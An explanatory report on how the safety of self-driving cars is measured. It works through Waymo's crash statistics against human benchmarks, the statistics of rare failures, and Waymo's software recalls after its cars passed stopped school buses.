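# Self-driving cars, medical AI and robots: what is in use and what has been shown to be safe

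## What it takes to show that an AI system is safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work in which a mistake can injure someone. They drive passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel, mark scans and patient records for a doctor's attention, and control robots that work near people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its service to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). Most of these AI systems are learned, which means that engineers fit a large statistical model to examples instead of writing down what it should do in each situation. An inspector cannot read such a model the way one reads the drawings of a bridge, so much of the case for its safety rests on its record so far.

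Demonstrated performance is how well a system has done in its tests, trials or miles up to now. Assured reliability is a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated rate under stated conditions of use. Suppose a proofreader finds no typos in the first 20 pages of a 300-page book. Those clean pages are demonstrated performance, but by the arithmetic in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010), up to 15% of pages, or 45 in the whole book, could still have typos. With 200 clean pages, the figure falls to 1.5%. A printer who promises fewer than one bad page in a hundred is claiming assured reliability. To justify that promise, the printer needs far more than 20 clean pages and some reason to think that the unread pages resemble those already checked.

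### Conditions, roles and the human benchmark

A safety claim holds only for the roads, weather, patients or workplaces for which the system was designed. In driving, these operating conditions are called the "operational design domain". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that supplies much of the car industry's vocabulary, gives as one example a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

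Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the conditions in which it is used. A model trained on one hospital's scans may be used on images from another make of scanner, and a car tested in dry cities may have to drive in snow. The shift can also happen within the declared operating conditions, because these cover only the factors people thought to list, such as road type and lighting, and a learned model may depend on others.

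SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who drives and who steps in when something fails. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, commonly called a driver assistance system, handles both while a person watches the road and takes over immediately if necessary. From Level 3 up, the software does all the driving and counts as an automated driving system. The person in a Level 3 car need not watch the road but must respond to a request to take over. Within its operating conditions, a Level 4 car can stop safely without help. A Level 5 car would handle any road and weather that a competent human driver could.

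A level describes how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep anything unexpected out of their way. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The level also depends on which feature is switched on, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 a minute later.

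Overreliance, also called automation bias, is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output, or to stop watching it, because it is usually right. It matters most where a person is the safety device, as at Level 2 or when a doctor checks a computer's alert. The person's formal role stays the same even if their attention lapses. Under SAE International's definitions, someone who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. But the lapse raises the combined failure rate, which is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the person misses. In a hypothetical case, if a machine errs once in 1,000 trials and its supervisor catches 99% of the errors, one error in 100,000 trials gets through. If the machine then becomes ten times better, but the supervisor grows so used to it that they miss half the errors, one error in 20,000 trials gets through,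 which is five times worse. A test of the machine alone would record the tenfold improvement but miss the rise in combined failures.

The human benchmark is the crash or error rate of people doing the same task in comparable conditions. A self-driving taxi that operates only on city streets should be compared with people driving on those streets, rather than with a national average that includes rural highways.

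### The rule of three

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A trial may be a page, a patient or a mile. A system that fails with probability r on each trial gets through all n with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This probability falls as r rises, and by convention statisticians reject values of r that put it below 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rn = 2.996, or about 3, so the cutoff is r ≈ 3/n.

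Thirty trials without a failure thus support a failure rate below 10% (the exact formula gives 9.5%), and 3,000 support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100 million, roughly the rate of deaths per mile on American roads, takes 300 million trials without a failure. Showing that a system's failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

The rule has a long history in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use it during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 50 keyhole operations without cutting a bile duct can, on that evidence, rule out only a bile duct injury rate above 6%.

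Some statisticians object that the rule ignores what was known before the trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over r that expresses existing knowledge, and updates it with the clean trials. Priors meant to express no knowledge are a poor alternative because they give different bounds. A flat prior gives almost exactly 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 1.9/n. The paper also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to a bad decision when it is used later. Using prior knowledge is good advice for an operation that surgeons have performed for decades. For a new driving system, however, the relevant knowledge comes mostly from the developer's own simulations and earlier software, and a regulator who has not examined those has little to put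 in the prior.

### How many miles it takes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the best-known application of the rule of three to cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, its record supports the claim that its fatality rate is no worse than the human one, at 95% confidence. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a fatality rate about 200 times the human one.

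The number of miles required also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. At that level, about 64 million fatality-free miles would be enough, compared with about 420 million at 99%.

All of these distances are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as people would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet 20% safer would have only a 9% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

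To show that a fleet is better than people takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock consider a fleet whose true fatality rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Deaths occur at random, so a count of x deaths carries an uncertainty of roughly √x, and the count has to grow until a gap of 20% stands clear of that noise. The required distance is

n = λ × (z / (h − λ))²

where h is the human rate, λ is the fleet's true rate and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. It comes to about 5 billion miles. Even then the fleet has only an even chance of passing, because luck may run against it. Statisticians call that chance the power of the test, and raising it to 80% means adding 0.842 to z, which brings the distance to more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Some 99 people would have died along the way, in a fleet that really was safer. For an improvement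 of 5% the figure is 215 billion miles. Secondary accounts often attach the 275 million miles to the claim that a fleet is 20% safer, and so understate the requirement about fortyfold.

Less serious events are more common and need less driving, as the results of Kalra and Paddock show (all at 95% confidence):

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
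|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes, the last column, may be a better measure than deaths because seat belts and airbags will keep preventing deaths whoever is driving. He read the required distance from RAND's graph as 1 million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's table gives 1.6 million, but his point still holds. The weakness of his argument is that it assumes automated cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. The count of human crashes is also incomplete,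 because many minor ones are never reported. Kalra and Paddock give 382 crashes per 100 million miles as a possible truer figure, compared with 190 reported. If a fleet recorded every crash and had 190 per 100 million miles, it would match the reported human rate but have about half the higher one.

Records of deaths are more complete, but the benchmark drawn from them changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2026), puts it at 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. For the first half of 2026, Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an NHTSA figure of 1.02, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12. The Council, a non-profit body, includes deaths on private roads, as Land Line's *Driving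 was up, but traffic fatalities were down in 2025* (2026) explains. The two figures differ by about a tenth, which is as large as some of the improvements a developer might hope to prove.

Larger fleets can drive the required miles sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would cover in six weeks the distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. Even 10,000 cars would need about five years to drive the 11 billion miles. But a company has that many cars on the road only once it is in business, so it would collect this evidence after the decision to deploy, which the evidence should have informed. Kalra accepted this and called widespread deployment the true test.

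### Three assumptions that learned systems strain

The arithmetic treats trials as independent, conditions as constant and the software as fixed.

Miles are independent if the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. But every car in a fleet may run the same model, so a situation that makes one car fail will tend to make the others fail too, and cars that drive the same streets repeat many of their trials. Suppose that 300 million clean miles consist of 3 million distinct situations, each met 100 times with the same result. The evidence then amounts to 3 million trials and supports a failure rate below 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100 million. Human drivers also share some weaknesses, but a weakness in one driver does not quickly spread to all the others.

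A system with a good safety record can become much less safe overall when a small share of its use moves to new conditions. For example, if a fleet has one fatal failure per 100 million miles on familiar roads and one per million miles on an unfamiliar kind of road, moving 1% of its driving to the unfamiliar kind roughly doubles its overall rate of fatal failures. Level 3 and 4 systems are supposed to prevent their own use outside their operating conditions, but this guards only against changes that someone foresaw.

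Liu and colleagues describe modern driving models as black boxes that can fail even during routine driving. They cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most miles are driven in ordinary conditions, and most crashes would happen there even if unusual conditions were several times as dangerous. It is still a reason not to limit tests to freak events. Liu and colleagues also point out that deep learning models behave nondeterministically, so a car that handles a test scenario once may fail when the test is repeated. Even thirty passes in a row through one scenario do not rule out a 10% failure rate in that scenario.

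Developers regularly update their software to improve the product, which breaks the assumption that the software is fixed. An update that removes one fault may introduce another, so strictly speaking each new version starts with no miles on its record. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to conventional software affects only one module. This is much harder to show for a neural network, because retraining can alter numbers throughout the model. A company with 10,000 cars in constant use and a new version every month would drive about 180 million miles on each version. Even if nobody died, that would be too few miles to show with 95% confidence that the cars match the human fatality rate. The company could pool the miles of several versions only by arguing that the latest is no worse than its predecessors, and the evidence for that has to come from simulation, track tests and analysis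 of the design. Developers can combine this evidence with the road record in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use.

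## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page called the Safety Impact hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which someone runs into a stationary Waymo.

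The gap between Waymo and human drivers is much wider for some types of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read the reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

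### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal government. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, as Espeland (2026) explains in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. NHTSA publishes the reports, so outsiders can check the counts.

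Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little so far. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, counting crashes gives a rate of one per 200 miles, while counting crashed vehicles gives two per 200 miles, or one per 100. The second rate is the fair comparison because Waymo records every crash its own cars are in.

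Waymo then makes two adjustments to the human crash rates. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts than in quiet ones, so it gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for those that people never report to the police. A federal estimate puts the unreported share at 32%, so the police-reported rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those benchmarks may be too low.

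Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas has much snow, so the results cannot be used to predict how the cars would do in it.

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo has driven most of its miles since that study.

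### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars. The rates for each city suggest that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

Waymo's rate is uncertain because it is based on only 3 serious crashes. If such crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A long-run average of 0.62 would then produce three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so the exact 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing these limits by the human benchmark of 58 crashes puts Waymo's serious-crash rate at between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Even at the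 upper limit, Waymo's rate would be lower than the human rate unless the benchmark were more than six times too high.

In earlier editions, Waymo reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles and then, in June, a 94% reduction over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). At the current benchmark rate, each percentage implies about three crashes. The improvement therefore seems to come from more miles without a serious crash rather than from any change in how the cars handled dangerous situations.

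Because the count is so small, the way crashes are classified also matters. A crash counts as serious only if the police report records a death or an "incapacitating" injury, and Waymo marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 about a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, but whether the crash counts as serious depends on how the police officer coded them. If three more crashes like this counted as serious, the reduction in serious crashes would be 90%, and at least 77% after allowing for chance.

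Because Waymo counts vehicles, a single crash can count twice. In November 2026, a speeding driver hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person had life-threatening injuries. That crash could add two to a total that stood at three.

### The insurers' institute

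The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The main problem was that companies had to report far more incidents than human drivers do. Until June 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report physical contact of almost any kind, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

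The researchers first merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They counted the 159 (22%) for which they answered "yes" or "maybe."

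Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes. They drove about 50 million miles in the period, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, based on 900,509 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report to police. Before they excluded the rest, the federal files held 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate for police-reported crashes. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had been wrong to exclude 139 of the 308 crashes they removed. That seems unlikely, because only 16% of the reports they excluded, across all companies, mentioned any police involvement.

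Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and its exact Poisson interval runs from about 4% to 58% lower. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers' according to the paper, and 4% higher according to the institute's press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin sample was two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance reported by Collision Repair Mag. This provides almost no evidence, because two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of human drivers' rate to nearly four times as high.

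### Why one figure is 68% and the other 95%

Most of the difference comes from what each comparison counts. The IIHS figure includes minor crashes that would have been reported to police, while Waymo's 95% covers only deaths and serious injuries. For crashes with an injury, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. An earlier Waymo study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), also found a larger reduction for injury crashes than for police-reported ones. It covered the company's first 7.1 million rider-only miles, and the reductions in the published version were 80% and 55%. The 55% is smaller than the reduction IIHS found for police-reported crashes.

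The human benchmarks differ too, as the rates for crashes with an injury show (all per million miles):

| Area | Human rate, IIHS | Same rate with the 32% correction | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo's cars, Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

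In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as IIHS's after the correction. This is probably because IIHS averaged human crashes over the Census Bureau's whole urban area, which extends well beyond the city, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars drove most. Waymo's approach is the better match in principle, so the 35% reduction in San Francisco is probably too low. But Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes there depends heavily on this one adjustment, and therefore on how well Waymo mapped crash risk.

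Even against the uncorrected IIHS rates, a much harsher benchmark, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that people often do not report. If the San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes were also 3.6 times too high, the expected number would fall from 58 to about 35. Waymo's three serious crashes would still be 91% fewer than expected, and at least 75% fewer after allowing for chance.

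The IIHS study used an independent method, but Waymo supplied the mileage data and wrote the crash descriptions that the researchers judged.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the party they hold responsible for a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

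Two injury claims is again a small number. A 92% reduction implies that about 25 were expected, and the exact confidence interval for two events includes reductions as small as 71%. The study comes closer than the other comparisons to measuring how well the cars themselves drive, because liability claims leave out most crashes that someone else caused. Its main weakness is that Waymo co-wrote it.

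### Companies that do not publish their mileage

In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) described the Standing General Order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles. The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies release little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

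A company's crash count can't be compared with the human crash rate unless we know how many miles its cars drove. For example, IIHS judged 10 crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between 2021 and 2024 serious enough to report to the police. That would be about two and a half times the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven 1 million miles, but only about a quarter of it if they had driven 10 million.

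Researchers can compare the kinds of crash a fleet has without knowing its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes from 2021 to 2024 in every operator's federal reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was similar, at 14 per 100, but the interval ran from 0 to 45. If drivers run into a robotaxi roughly in proportion to how much it drives, the ratio also gives some indication of how often it hits others. That assumption fails if the robotaxi causes people to hit it by braking abruptly. Jang states that a mix of crash types cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

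The federal files are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver in a driverless car, whereas Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" therefore gets Waymo's crashes and almost no other company's. Operators also tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving. They also want limits on how much of a crash description a company can black out.

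### What the record shows about deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. On 19 January 2025, several vehicles collided at high speed at Sixth and Harrison streets in San Francisco, according to *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a page by the law firm Hastings and Hastings. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Boing Boing (2025) reported another in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The Dallas death came after the June data and outside the five areas, so the 271.3 million miles include two known fatal crashes.

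Waymo includes deaths in its serious category, which held three crashes. At most three crashes could therefore have been fatal, unless a police report is still missing.

Crashes should count in Waymo's record whoever caused them, because human drivers also get caught up in crashes that others cause. Waymo records the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of a crash, and the human benchmark works the same way. In July 2026, for example, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to the company's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Her injuries can count against Waymo although its car did not hit her. Anyone who removes such crashes from Waymo's record must also remove them from the human benchmark,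 which lowers the benchmark and raises the number of miles needed to show that Waymo does better.

Under Kalra and Paddock's test, a self-driving fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the national rate. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its record includes two deaths, which raises the required distance to about 578 million miles.

The national rate is a poor comparison for Waymo's count because it measures people killed per mile, including on freeways, while Waymo counts each of its cars in a fatal crash, and several vehicles may be involved in one death. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times in 271.3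 million miles, compared with two for Waymo. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer such involvements about 6% of the time. If the third serious crash also killed someone, Waymo's count would be three, and the chance of three or fewer would be 15%.

This is a rough estimate, because the human rate comes from earlier years and isn't adjusted for where Waymo drives. It suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but it falls just short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

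Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries is better evidence because it comes from real roads. Deaths would fall at least as much if Waymo's serious crashes were no more likely to kill than those of human drivers, but three cases are too few to check this.

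### Objections and Waymo's replies

Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that cities with Waymos have not become safer. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. (The article calls the change in injuries 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.) In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. Waymo replies that its cars are one of many tools for road safety. The Phoenix figures are weak evidence because Waymo had driven only 7.1 million rider-only miles across all its cities by October 2023, and human drivers would have had about 0.16 fatal crash involvements over that distance. The San Francisco figures are stronger evidence against any claim that robotaxis have already transformed a city's safety. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided about 500 injury crashes in the Bay Area over several years, including ones that nobody would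 have reported. Ordinary changes in traffic could hide an effect of that size.

Critics also say that average human drivers are too low a standard, since they include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on real roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which is needed to calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues note that both comparisons, with average drivers and with sober, attentive ones, are legitimate. A lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a car safe.

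For single crashes, Waymo compares its cars with an attentive driver. On 23 January 2026, one of them hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model of a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only reactions after the child appeared. A careful driver might already have slowed down because there were double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Federal investigators opened inquiries into the crash.

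Waymo's injury rate is also lower partly because a car on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS comparison, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. That drop means empty cars cannot account for the whole result.

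The counting rules also miss some harm that a Waymo may cause. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, and the report mentions no such contact. The company points out that police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to human drivers. The rule would still favour Waymo if its cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

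The largest open question is whether robotaxis add traffic. If a Waymo has 18% of the human injury-crash rate, it would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo's argument that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel out its benefit therefore does not follow from its figures. A robotaxi trip taken instead of the subway replaces no car miles, so every mile of it adds some risk, as do the empty miles before and after it.

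## Waymo's recalls for school buses, flooded roads and roadworks

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. It hit nobody, so comparisons of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers don't count the event. A fleet can crash far less often than people and still repeat one mistake, because all its cars run much the same software. Over the following year, Waymo filed recalls over its cars driving past school buses, into flood water and through freeway roadworks. In each case, some of its cars made a similar mistake after the first fix.

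### Certify first, investigate later

No federal agency has to approve a car's driving software before it goes on the road. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet its safety standards, and that it investigates possible defects afterwards (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). The agency can demand data and documents from a company. A company that fails to answer risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, up to a total of about $139 million, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

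A recall is the formal correction of a defect in products already in use. For most cars, the owner gets a letter and takes the car to a garage. Waymo owns all its cars and can update their software remotely, so it sometimes files the recall after finishing the repair. In May 2025, for example, it recalled software versions older than a November 2024 release, in 1,212 cars (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). Waymo's cars usually stay on the road during a recall. If NHTSA later doubts that the repair worked, it can open a "recall query".

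### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

The Atlanta car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

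Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and November, and the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 from the start of the school year. In one Austin case, the Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

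Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep the cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which included school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had detected a school bus and slowed or stopped for it could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on, because the software put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped. The fix reversed that order. Because the fault came with the August release, miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed it.

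Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. An edge case is normally a rare situation at the limits of what a system can handle, but school buses run every school day, and Waymo had already designed features for them.

The filing also does not account for all the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin and Atlanta together had counted 25 incidents by late November. The August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so it could not have caused any Atlanta incident from the spring or early summer.

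Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Austin's schools still wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to the district's police chief (quoted in Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the filing is dated 10 December.

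By then, Austin had reported new violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three after the update. Some of the cars involved in the five violations may still have had the old software, because the update took 12 days to reach every car.

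### A wrong answer from a person

That explanation does not account for an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends changes, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

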